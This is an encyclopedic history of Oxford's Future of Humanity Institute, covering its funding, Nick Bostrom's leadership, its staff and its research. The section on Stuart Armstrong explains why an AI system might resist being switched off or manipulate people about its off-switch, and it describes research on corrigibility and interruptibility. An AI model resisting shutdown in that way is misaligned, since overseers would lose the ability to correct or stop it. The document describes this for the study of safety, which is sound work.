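# Leadership of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

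## How the institute was founded, funded and placed within Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term future, especially existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and was its only director. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, economics and other subjects, and were among the first academics to treat advanced artificial intelligence as a danger worth studying. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the closing notice on FHI's website, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

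Most of the detailed history comes from people who worked at FHI. The fullest account is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), usually known as the Final Report. Sandberg had been at FHI since January 2006, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Oxford has said far less, and it replied to Ough's detailed questions with the short statement it had already issued on the closure.

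### James Martin's gift

FHI began as a small part of a project funded by James Martin, an entrepreneur who had made his name bringing computing into business and government. In June 2005 he gave Oxford the money for a new interdisciplinary research school. The gift was the largest benefaction in the University's history, according to the Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Dr James Martin*. Accounts of its size differ. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, reported £60m, while Ough puts the total at over £70m. The Times Higher Education's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* (2005) described the gift as an endowment of £3m a year. The James Martin 21st Century School, which later became the Oxford Martin School, used the money to support research teams across the University.

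Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty and had already published on existential risk. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom learned of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the University's development office. FHI lore has it that Oxford also seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors, and that Martin was captivated. Ough gives reasons to treat this story with caution: Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when, he says there was no single turning point, and Martin died in 2013. The dinner may well have taken place, but the story is second-hand.

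The School's first grant was enough to employ a few people for three years. With extensions it came to £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, or less than £200,000 a year. Sandberg recalls that Martin, besides giving money, argued for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research. FHI's job within the School was to look out for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes worked on more specific topics. The School also pressed its researchers to explain how their work could change anything outside the university and helped them reach policymakers.

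### A research unit inside the Faculty

The Oxford Martin School provided FHI with funds and contacts, but *Trajan House*, a page from the University of Oxford's estates office, describes the institute as a research unit within the Faculty of Philosophy. This administrative arrangement affected each step between a donor's decision and a researcher's first day.

Donors who wanted to support FHI normally gave the money to the University. For example, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave the University £323,646 to support the political scientist Allan Dafoe's work at FHI on the global politics of AI. Grants then had to reach FHI's account in the Faculty. Sandberg describes one small grant that took 308 emails to get there after both the funder and the University had approved it. An FHI administrator jokingly defined a unit, "the Oxford", as the work of reading and writing 308 emails.

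FHI also hired through the Faculty. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg in 2005, and in the early years people from outside FHI sat on the panels that appointed its researchers. University pay rules limited what FHI could offer. The institute wanted computer scientists and biologists as well as philosophers, but Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior appointment for someone whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. Researchers usually came on contracts of two or three years, so renewal came up often.

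Bostrom could therefore decide what FHI should study and persuade donors to pay for it, but he could not hire anyone or spend the money without the Faculty. The panels also had some indirect influence on the research, because early candidates needed a record that outside academics could recognise.

Open Philanthropy paid $400,000 towards FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the University, and gave Effective Ventures Foundation £1.5m for FHI's office space. Despite these grants, staff on University contracts still depended on the Faculty.

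### From three researchers to about forty staff

At first FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. By November 2012 it had seven full-time researchers, its largest team up to then, according to its academic project manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Maxwell 2012, *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*). Sandberg puts the peak at around 40 staff, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 40 includes the operations staff who handled hiring, money, offices and events. Even so, FHI grew enough to upset its relation with its host. Ough writes that FHI became bigger than the Faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

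Much of the expansion came after 2016, through new groups on AI governance and biological risk and the Research Scholars Programme, which from 2018 offered two-year posts to early-career researchers. By the time the operations manager Tanya Singh left in June 2022, headcount had fallen back to its level when she arrived in 2017.

For most of its existence, FHI worked in Littlegate House, an office building on St Ebbe's Street. It shared the building with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was slightly older and had helped start FHI. Around 2011 FHI moved downstairs into larger rooms, and by October 2019 it had filled those too. Sandberg remembers desks in every possible space and research meetings with standing room only.

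In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, on Mill Street. The University leased about half of the building for FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, another research unit of the Faculty. The University's estates office said the move was meant to give both institutes room to expand, but the hiring freeze had already begun when FHI arrived. The Centre for Effective Altruism leased the other half of the building. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and FHI's Toby Ord was one of its founders.

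### Where the money came from

The amounts below are from Sandberg, but the words "up to" in the last row are from the Oxford Martin School's announcement. The date of the European Research Council grant is from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

| Years | Funder | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3m |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | £1.2m |
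| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2m |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3m |

The Martin School, Amlin and private money adds up to £4.16m over roughly a decade. The 2018 grant was about 3.2 times as large, and it was meant to cover three years. (Sandberg also mentions £225,000 from a private donor alongside the second Martin grant. If his total for private donors leaves that out, the ratio falls to 3.0.)

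Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. Those shares match the £4.16m, so they cannot include every source. They leave out a European Union project of 2006 to 2008 and both large grants of 2015. One came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, in its first round of grants for AI safety. The other came from the European Research Council, which funds academic research across Europe, for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. By March 2017, academic grants made up most of FHI's income, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017).

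The £13.3m reported for FHI's 2018 grant was a maximum. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced £6m up front, with further funds for recruiting staff, and called the donation the largest in the Faculty's history. The grantmaker's record, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), gives a slightly higher maximum of £13,428,434. It lists $12.25m (roughly £9m to £10m) as committed and the rest as conditional on successful hiring. The committed part alone was more than twice what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given before. But FHI could not hire without the Faculty, and Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent.

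Open Philanthropy knew FHI well. Nick Beckstead, who investigated both grants, had been a research fellow there, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014) lists him in that role. Open Philanthropy lists eight awards to FHI, worth about $20.4m in total, including two for the Research Scholars Programme and one for doctoral students. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Since 18 November 2025 the grantmaker has been called Coefficient Giving (2025).

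### What the funders' terms meant for the research

In the early years FHI's researchers took on some work because somebody would pay for it. Their first major project was ENHANCE, a European Union project on the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that is missing from Sandberg's percentages. Sandberg says the group produced the necessary "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions it really cared about. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been done to satisfy grants. He quotes an online comment in which an FHI member complained that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and worried that private donors would then hold the less relevant work against the institute.

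Enhancement is a mixed example, since Bostrom and Sandberg were interested in it long before anyone funded them to study it. Amlin is a clearer one. Insurers relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk, and the company wanted to know whether a shared flaw could hurt many of them at once. FHI researchers studied the biases and systemic risks, and by 2015 they had a scoring system for systemic risk. Ough calls this research an obligation that came with the money. Sandberg found the project fascinating, by Ough's account, but judged it a poor natural fit. The work later passed to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

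Restricted funding could also produce good work. The second Martin School grant paid for a programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom directed from the same premises. There Carl Frey and Michael Osborne developed their widely cited estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. The programme also brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher whom Sandberg largely credits for FHI's AI conferences.

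General funds also helped FHI manage the gaps between grants, which arrived at irregular intervals. In early 2017 it was spending around £1m a year and had unrestricted reserves of about £327,000, or roughly four months' costs. FHI planned to add £1m of the 2017 grant to those reserves, which would then cover a little over a year. Open Philanthropy said this would let FHI make a job offer without waiting to hear about a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

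Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was for general support, while the largest parts of its 2018 grant were for the Research Scholars Programme, biosecurity and AI governance. Sandberg describes the money as unrestricted, which fits the first grant better than the second. Still, FHI had chosen these subjects itself, and staff could now form their own groups with wide autonomy.

FHI turned towards AI before it received large grants from big donors. Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, in 2009. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, while the Martin School was still its main backer. The larger grants followed the book's success and allowed FHI to employ many more people on problems it had already chosen. The Faculty had to process each new appointment.

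## How Nick Bostrom directed the institute and who ran its operations

Bostrom thought his main job as director was to find exceptional people and keep distractions away from them. He compared his staff to jewels, telling Ough he wanted a setting that would let them "scintillate and do their thing". FHI had little formal structure, and a small operations staff dealt with Oxford's administration.

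### Hiring, meetings and publications

Bostrom wanted "brainpower especially" in his first hires, along with a willingness to work on questions that had no agreed method. He preferred generalists to specialists. Sandberg, for example, had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and Ord had moved from computer science to philosophy. Oxford's rules favoured people who had held postdoctoral posts at elite universities. Sandberg thinks this worked against minorities and says it sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

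FHI did not require its researchers to teach, and over time it put less pressure on them to publish in the usual academic venues. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while at FHI "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world". Sandberg likewise remembers that FHI gave little weight to credentials or mainstream acceptance. The institute held very few planning meetings. Most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, and many were informal.

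In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called the research agenda "opportunistic". He wanted FHI to work on questions where its researchers could make progress and whose answers would most help humanity navigate its future. The staff discussed priorities regularly and tried to avoid topics that other people could handle equally well. FHI would move on from a subject once enough researchers elsewhere were working on it.

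In personal reflections that a reader copied into the online discussion of his history, Sandberg later wrote that FHI had developed a shared model of the world and the future, and that this model may have needed more constant challenge. This is a plausible result of Bostrom's method, because a group that chooses members by its own standards and cares little about journals will hear less from outsiders who disagree with it.

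### Why contracts were short

According to Sandberg, it was basically impossible to fire anyone at the University. FHI therefore kept its contracts short and let them lapse if the person was a poor fit. This allowed it to take chances on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired.

The estimate is rough and does not separate people who were a poor fit from people whose funding had run out. FHI's first grant lasted only three years, so permanent posts would have been hard to offer in any case. A few senior researchers still had long careers there on short contracts. Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler all stayed until the institute closed.

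Sandberg saw another benefit in short contracts, writing that they selected people who truly loved the work over "careerists". In the discussion of his report, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that short contracts, though useful for trying out junior researchers, exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a tenured post for a temporary one. These academics may love the work just as much. Another commenter said that job insecurity harms mental health, and suggested that a future institute should set up outside a university and offer reasonable security.

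Chappell's objection seems right, if limited. FHI was trying to build a new field, and experienced academics could have brought knowledge and standing that younger researchers lacked. FHI also kept renewing Sandberg's own contract, which may have influenced his view of who the contracts selected.

### How a chapter on AI changed the agenda

FHI's members had talked about the dangers of AI for years before it became a core part of their academic research. The change began with a book Bostrom started in 2009, which was meant to cover existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. Sandberg recalls that this chapter soon got "out of hand". The problem, especially with machines that could improve themselves, proved deeper than Bostrom had expected, and the chapter became a long research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence*.

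While Bostrom was still writing, his colleagues discussed the drafts in a study group on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and wrote papers of their own. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and circulated an early manuscript to attendees. It held two more AI conferences, in December 2012 and September 2013. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, FHI's first researchers in technical AI safety, worked on how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend.

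The publications listed in Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* follow the same course. Around 2006 to 2009 he wrote often about human enhancement. In 2012 he published three journal papers on AI, including one with Armstrong and Sandberg on how to control an "oracle", an AI that would only answer questions. The next year he, Armstrong and Carl Shulman mathematically modelled a race to build advanced AI in which competitors neglect safety to finish first.

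FHI wound down most of its work on enhancement. By about 2010 its members had come to think the subject would matter less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Sandberg carried on with the ethics of neuroscience anyway, so Bostrom evidently did not make everyone follow him and seems to have relied on persuasion. Sandberg told Ough that Bostrom is at his best when he takes an important question and explains "why it is the most important thing in the universe".

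After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, AI became one of FHI's signature subjects. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on future technologies in October 2015. FHI's researchers came to think that a technical solution would not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to develop and use AI safely. FHI therefore took up AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage the technology. Later, Bostrom encouraged his staff to ask whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

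### The people who dealt with the University

Bostrom usually arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and staff seldom disturbed him. Ough writes that, by all accounts, he spent little time on relations with the Faculty. The operations staff had to handle those relations for him.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined in 2011 and worked at FHI for about four years. He found that his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted whatever FHI wanted to do. He arranged monthly meetings with the administrator, where he explained FHI's plans and they worked out how to carry them out. By his account, nearly everything turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. FHI's failure to do these things had been creating a lot of extra work for the administrator, who afterwards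 regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines and once spent Easter Monday sorting out an urgent visa problem.

The administrator might tell the story differently. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that he had "semi-rescued" relations with the Faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least for a time. He expects that friction in FHI's later years was too entrenched for the same approach to work. Still, some of the early obstacles went away when FHI changed its habits, which is good evidence that those habits had caused them.

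While still at FHI, Ó hÉigeartaigh helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and became its founding executive director. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was working at FHI by 2014, and Bostrom later praised him for clearing his in-tray over the weekends. Bowerman was assistant director from 2015 to 2017.

Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, started at FHI by volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks. Bostrom told Ough that a Yale lawyer, evidently Flynn, started as an unpaid intern and then took an administrative job that paid "next to nothing" because of university salary rules. Flynn dealt with the Faculty for about three and a half years, and needed 308 emails to get one approved grant into FHI's account.

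He confirmed in the discussion of Sandberg's report that the number was not an exaggeration. Even at three minutes an email, the task would have taken more than 15 hours.

Flynn's emails show how much work one payment could take, but they are harder to interpret than Ó hÉigeartaigh's meetings because Flynn does not say what the emails were about or why the payment stalled. A slow Faculty, missing paperwork from FHI or a complicated University rule could each explain the long correspondence. Flynn blames Oxford more for the poor relationship than Ó hÉigeartaigh does, although he has said that people should take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously.

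Tanya Singh worked at FHI from 2017 to June 2022. She held several senior operations roles and at times was also Bostrom's executive assistant. According to Ough, when she left, the Faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours.

Several of these people also did research. Sandberg says that most of FHI's really successful operations staff took part in its discussions and helped write papers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and the biologist Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. Flynn wrote a chapter with Bostrom and Allan Dafoe on what good policy for superintelligent machines would require. Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to hire curious operations staff who understand its aims.

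### Overwork

Bostrom thought that even FHI's own researchers probably did not appreciate how hard the operations staff worked. He called their efforts heroic in a tribute that Sandberg quotes, and said that Singh had put in "literal 21 or 22 hour workdays" for weeks on end. Flynn, who was there, says that this is true, though it is hard to believe.

Flynn was uneasy about the praise. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that he was deeply grateful to the operations staff and believed they had kept FHI running long enough for its work to spread. But he also wrote that their sacrifices had "terrible consequences for their physical and mental health" and harmed their family lives and sometimes their careers. He did not want others to make the same choice.

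Ó hÉigeartaigh strongly agreed, and put more of the blame on how FHI was run. He said that FHI had praised people for working extremely long hours when it should have fixed a "clearly dysfunctional situation", and that this contributed to his decision to leave. He also said that the Faculty was not the only source of the administrative load. He accepted that the problems might have been impossible to fix in later years, after FHI and the Faculty had fallen out, but he was certain that FHI could have fixed them while he was there.

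His monthly meetings support him on this point, since they took a little of one person's time and seem to have saved far more. Bostrom, in his tribute, treats the long hours as proof of his staff's devotion, which they no doubt were. The hours also suggest that FHI had too few people doing this work or did too much of it inefficiently, and a director is partly responsible for both.

### Criticism of Bostrom's management

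The most detailed internal criticism came from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme. He resigned in August 2021 and explained why in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes its tone as gentle and its substance as serious. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also thought that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University, and that this had harmed the institute.

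The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He attributed it to a habit of extreme openness among effective altruists and said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. This may be a fair complaint about how widely Cotton-Barratt shared the letter, but in the reply Ough reports, Bostrom did not address delegation, communication or his own neglect of the University.

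Singh's account fits what Cotton-Barratt wrote. She worked closely with Bostrom for about five years, yet she told Ough that she had knocked on his office door only seven or eight times. Staff stayed away because they knew interruptions broke his concentration. This protected his research, but it must also have made it harder to get a quick decision from him.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI, blamed the problem on Bostrom's character. In Ough's paraphrase, she said that his autocratic leadership had overridden signs that things were going wrong. She told Ough that stubbornness is a quality "you might want in a philosopher", but perhaps not in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom's stubbornness contributed both to FHI's intellectual independence and to its administrative troubles, and wishes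 he had applied it more selectively.

The institute held few meetings and gave researchers a lot of freedom. This is compatible with describing Bostrom as "autocratic", because he could let researchers choose their own subjects while keeping control of decisions about the institute itself. Cotton-Barratt's complaint about delegation also suggests that he kept that control.

Sandberg is much more sympathetic to Bostrom, but he accepts some of the criticism. FHI began with a handful of people who could settle things by talking. Sandberg writes that a growing organisation needs to replace such informal habits with a proper structure, without becoming rigid, and that "we somewhat failed" to do this. He also admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics. He uses "we" throughout and does not single out Bostrom.

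According to Ough, FHI's senior staff discussed a remedy in the institute's later years in which Bostrom would keep directing the research while a chief executive took over management. They never carried out the plan, but their discussion suggests that they valued his intellectual leadership and wanted somebody else to run the institute.

Former colleagues, including critics, praise Bostrom mostly for his thinking and independence. Few defend his handling of the University, and several who worked with him in different years criticise it. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom "did a great job building FHI", and said he had written the letter in the hope of improving the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh believes that Bostrom, despite opposition, made some correct decisions that Ó hÉigeartaigh would not have had the courage to make himself. Another former colleague told Ough that Bostrom had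 seemed from the outside much like FHI's other researchers, and that the difference became obvious only in discussion.

### Bostrom's work since 2024

Bostrom already had another place to work when Oxford closed FHI. He lists his current post, since 2024, as founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit. Macrostrategy is the study of how present-day actions may affect humanity's long-term future. A commenter on Sandberg's report found that the organisation had registered as a company in August 2023, eight months before the closure, with Toby Newberry as its director. Newberry had previously worked in Oxford's research institutes on the long-term future.

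Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* came out on 27 March 2024, three weeks before FHI closed. It asks what would give people's lives meaning if AI had solved their practical problems. He told Ough that he was now "a free man" and had had enough of academia. According to Ough, it may be his last book, because Bostrom expects powerful AI soon and thinks shorter projects suit the time left.

Bostrom's recent papers are shorter. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences of very powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos, and that people who build advanced AI should take these norms into account. In another paper, he and Shulman propose ways humans might live alongside AI systems that have moral status and political rights.

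In 2025 Bostrom told the *London Standard* that "it's all happening now" (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). He said that the speed of recent progress in AI had impressed him. He appeared at the World Science Festival on 17 April 2026, and by August his home page said he was "mostly thinking about AI-related stuff". He still discusses the hopes for longer life that he held before he founded FHI. In November 2026 he said that advanced AI could eventually help raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, though this figure remains theoretical (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*).

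## The senior researchers and the groups they led

Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord, Eric Drexler and Stuart Armstrong shaped FHI's research mainly through their own books and papers and their conversations with colleagues, without needing a large staff. Allan Dafoe and Owen Cotton-Barratt each led a programme and supervised other people.

Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book, that the senior researchers thought in different ways. Bostrom sorted vague ideas into categories, Ord tried to put numbers on everything, and Drexler started from a blueprint, as an engineer would. Sandberg was the most easily distracted. He told Ough that he often stood around in a dripping raincoat while somebody explained an idea to him.

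### Anders Sandberg

Sandberg worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed. In May 2007 the institute held a two-day workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's working structure into software. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap, which FHI published in 2008. The roadmap divided the task into steps and described the technology each would need. Researchers would have to scan a brain finely enough to trace its cells and connections, convert the images into a model, and run the model on a computer.

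FHI helped hold a second workshop in 2023. Sandberg writes that many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 had by then become practical reality. He evidently means parts of the method rather than a complete emulation, because he also describes turning scans into computer models as a goal researchers are still pursuing.

In FHI's last years, Sandberg started Grand Futures, a programme on the physical limits of what any civilisation could achieve. Its main method was exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to estimate what a technology could do before anyone can build it. He and Armstrong had used it in a 2013 paper, *Eternity in Six Hours*, to estimate that a civilisation could launch probes towards every galaxy within reach using about six hours of its star's energy.

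Sandberg has put most of the programme's results into a book, also called *Grand Futures*. In 2025, Ough expected it to appear soon. By then Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, an independent institute in Stockholm.

### Toby Ord

Ord was one of Bostrom's first choices for FHI and stayed until the end. In his book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. He estimated the risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each, and from all natural risks together at one in ten thousand.

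Ord's estimate for natural risks has the best support. Humans have survived roughly 2,000 centuries of asteroids, volcanoes and disease, so the chance of natural extinction in any one century is probably small. There is no such record for AI or engineered pathogens, so Ord had to rely on his own judgement. He warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, but even an error of that size would leave his estimate of the risk from AI well above his estimate for nuclear war.

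Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risk and contributed to the UN's *Human Development Report* for 2020. The following year Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Ord and ten co-authors also wrote *Future Proof* (2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which the Paymaster General praised in a speech. Sandberg concludes that *The Precipice* influenced policy in Britain and at the UN. His examples show that officials knew Ord's work and wanted his advice, but he names no policy that they changed because of it.

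Ough reports that by 2025 Ord was working at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit, independent of the University, that studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

### Eric Drexler and Armstrong on AI safety

Drexler was already famous for his work on nanotechnology when he joined FHI in 2011. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised many safety researchers' assumption that advanced AI would be one very capable system pursuing its own goal in the world. He thought it could instead come as many services, each with a bounded task. One system might translate documents while another designed computer chips, and neither would need plans of its own. Even improving AI could be divided into such tasks. People could then have most of the benefits of superintelligence without building a single agent that might turn against them.

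FHI published Drexler's argument against a view that Bostrom's book had done much to spread. This is some evidence against the worry that its researchers all thought alike.

Drexler's forecast now looks partly right. Companies do sell AI as a service, and Sandberg believes Drexler anticipated much of what followed. But one language model can now do many of the jobs Drexler gave to separate systems, and developers are also building agents. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, the AI governance centre that grew up at FHI, describes systems that can plan, make phone calls and buy goods online. Drexler is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, according to GovAI's *Team* page.

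Armstrong worked on how to switch an AI off. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In a report that FHI published in 2010, the year before it hired him as an AI safety researcher, Armstrong proposed "utility indifference". If a system's expected score is 100 if it keeps running and 20 if somebody switches it off, its designers could add 80 points to the second outcome. Its expected score would then be 100 either way, so it would gain nothing by resisting the switch or by tricking someone into pressing it.

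Armstrong and three co-authors discussed a weakness of the proposal in *Corrigibility* (2015). A system that does not care whether people switch it off also has no reason to keep the switch working.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied a related problem in systems that learn from rewards. If people carry a robot indoors whenever it rains, it may learn to prefer indoor jobs because nobody interrupts those. Armstrong and Orseau showed that one standard learning method already avoids this bias and that another needs only a small change to do so.

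Both ideas suit a system whose designers can write down its reward or choose its learning rule. They are harder to apply to today's language models, which pick up their tendencies from vast amounts of text and further training. Nobody can add Armstrong's 80 points to such a model's goals, because nobody has a formula for those goals. The problem has become more pressing as AI agents do more on their own. By 2025 Armstrong was co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI.

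### How three of them explained an empty galaxy

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. Sandberg and Armstrong's work on travel between galaxies made this more puzzling, because it implied that aliens could have reached us from other galaxies too.

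In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord traced the paradox to how people estimate the number of alien civilizations. The usual method multiplies factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of suitable planets where life begins. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor, treating it as certain.

The authors show the effect with an invented example. Nine factors, multiplied together, give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star. Each factor could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Someone who enters the midpoint, 0.1, nine times gets a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars that makes 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none at all is

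(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

An empty galaxy would then be astonishing. But when a computer repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

The average in the second calculation is still 100 civilisations, but a small number of very crowded galaxies account for most of it, and in half of the draws the expected number is below nine. A few low factors can make the product tiny, and using single guesses leaves out this possibility.

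The researchers then turned to the real factors. They first combined other scientists' published estimates, then chose ranges of their own. Finally, they accounted for the fact that nobody has detected any aliens.

| Method | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixing published estimates | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
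| The authors' ranges, allowing for the lack of detections | 53% to 99.6% | 39% to 85% |

The last row covers a wide range because some evidence counts for much more than the rest. Radio searches of nearby stars barely change the answer, but the absence of settlers changes it a great deal if they could cross the galaxy.

Most of the uncertainty in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" comes from the origin of life, for which the paper uses a range with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This range is a judgement, and someone who thinks that chemistry rules out such extreme rarity will find an empty galaxy less likely. But the paper deliberately makes some assumptions that favour life. It centres the range on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and still finds a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy when every other factor is set to its most optimistic published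 value.

The result mattered to FHI because some people had worried that if life is common and we hear nothing from it, civilisations may tend to destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues found that the silence should mainly make us think that life rarely begins. It hardly changes their estimate of how long civilisations last, so it is only weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. They add that this conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

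All three wrote the paper, and Sandberg also reviewed the literature and ran the simulations. Drexler had been studying models of life's origin at FHI since at least February 2016. The European Research Council paid for the project, which is consistent with its grant to FHI for work on radical uncertainty.

### Allan Dafoe and the growth of GovAI

Dafoe, a political scientist, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. He came to FHI the next year to set up the Governance of AI Program, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, in 2018. GovAI now dates its founding to the Yale group. Its early members at Oxford included Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung and Carrick Flynn, the lawyer who also handled FHI's paperwork.

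In 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which sorted the new field's questions under three headings. The "technical landscape" covered what AI might soon be able to do and what it would take to build it. "AI politics" covered how governments, companies and the public would compete or cooperate over the technology. "Ideal governance" covered what institutions people should want if they could choose. An economist or a lawyer with no background in AI could find a question in the agenda to work on. Sandberg writes that with the programme and the agenda, the field had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI".

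The group's researchers worked on practical questions. In 2018, Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI capabilities that corrected several common misconceptions about the country's competition with the United States. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Companies might agree to this while such profits are still unlikely, but would be much less willing once they had the money. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi looked for lessons about AI in the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control.

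GovAI became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI staff gave a different reason at the time in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. They wrote that Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at DeepMind, but that the University had told them he could not hold both posts and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his holding both. They added that they had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because its administrative costs would be much lower, and that most of their members worked outside Oxford anyway.

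GovAI's explanation is better evidence of what prompted the move, because staff gave it at the time and named a specific event. But they also had reason to be tactful, because five people from FHI, including Ord and Garfinkel, expected to take part in the new organisation and were waiting for the University's approval. FHI's hiring freeze had begun the year before and may well have made leaving more attractive, though the announcement does not mention it.

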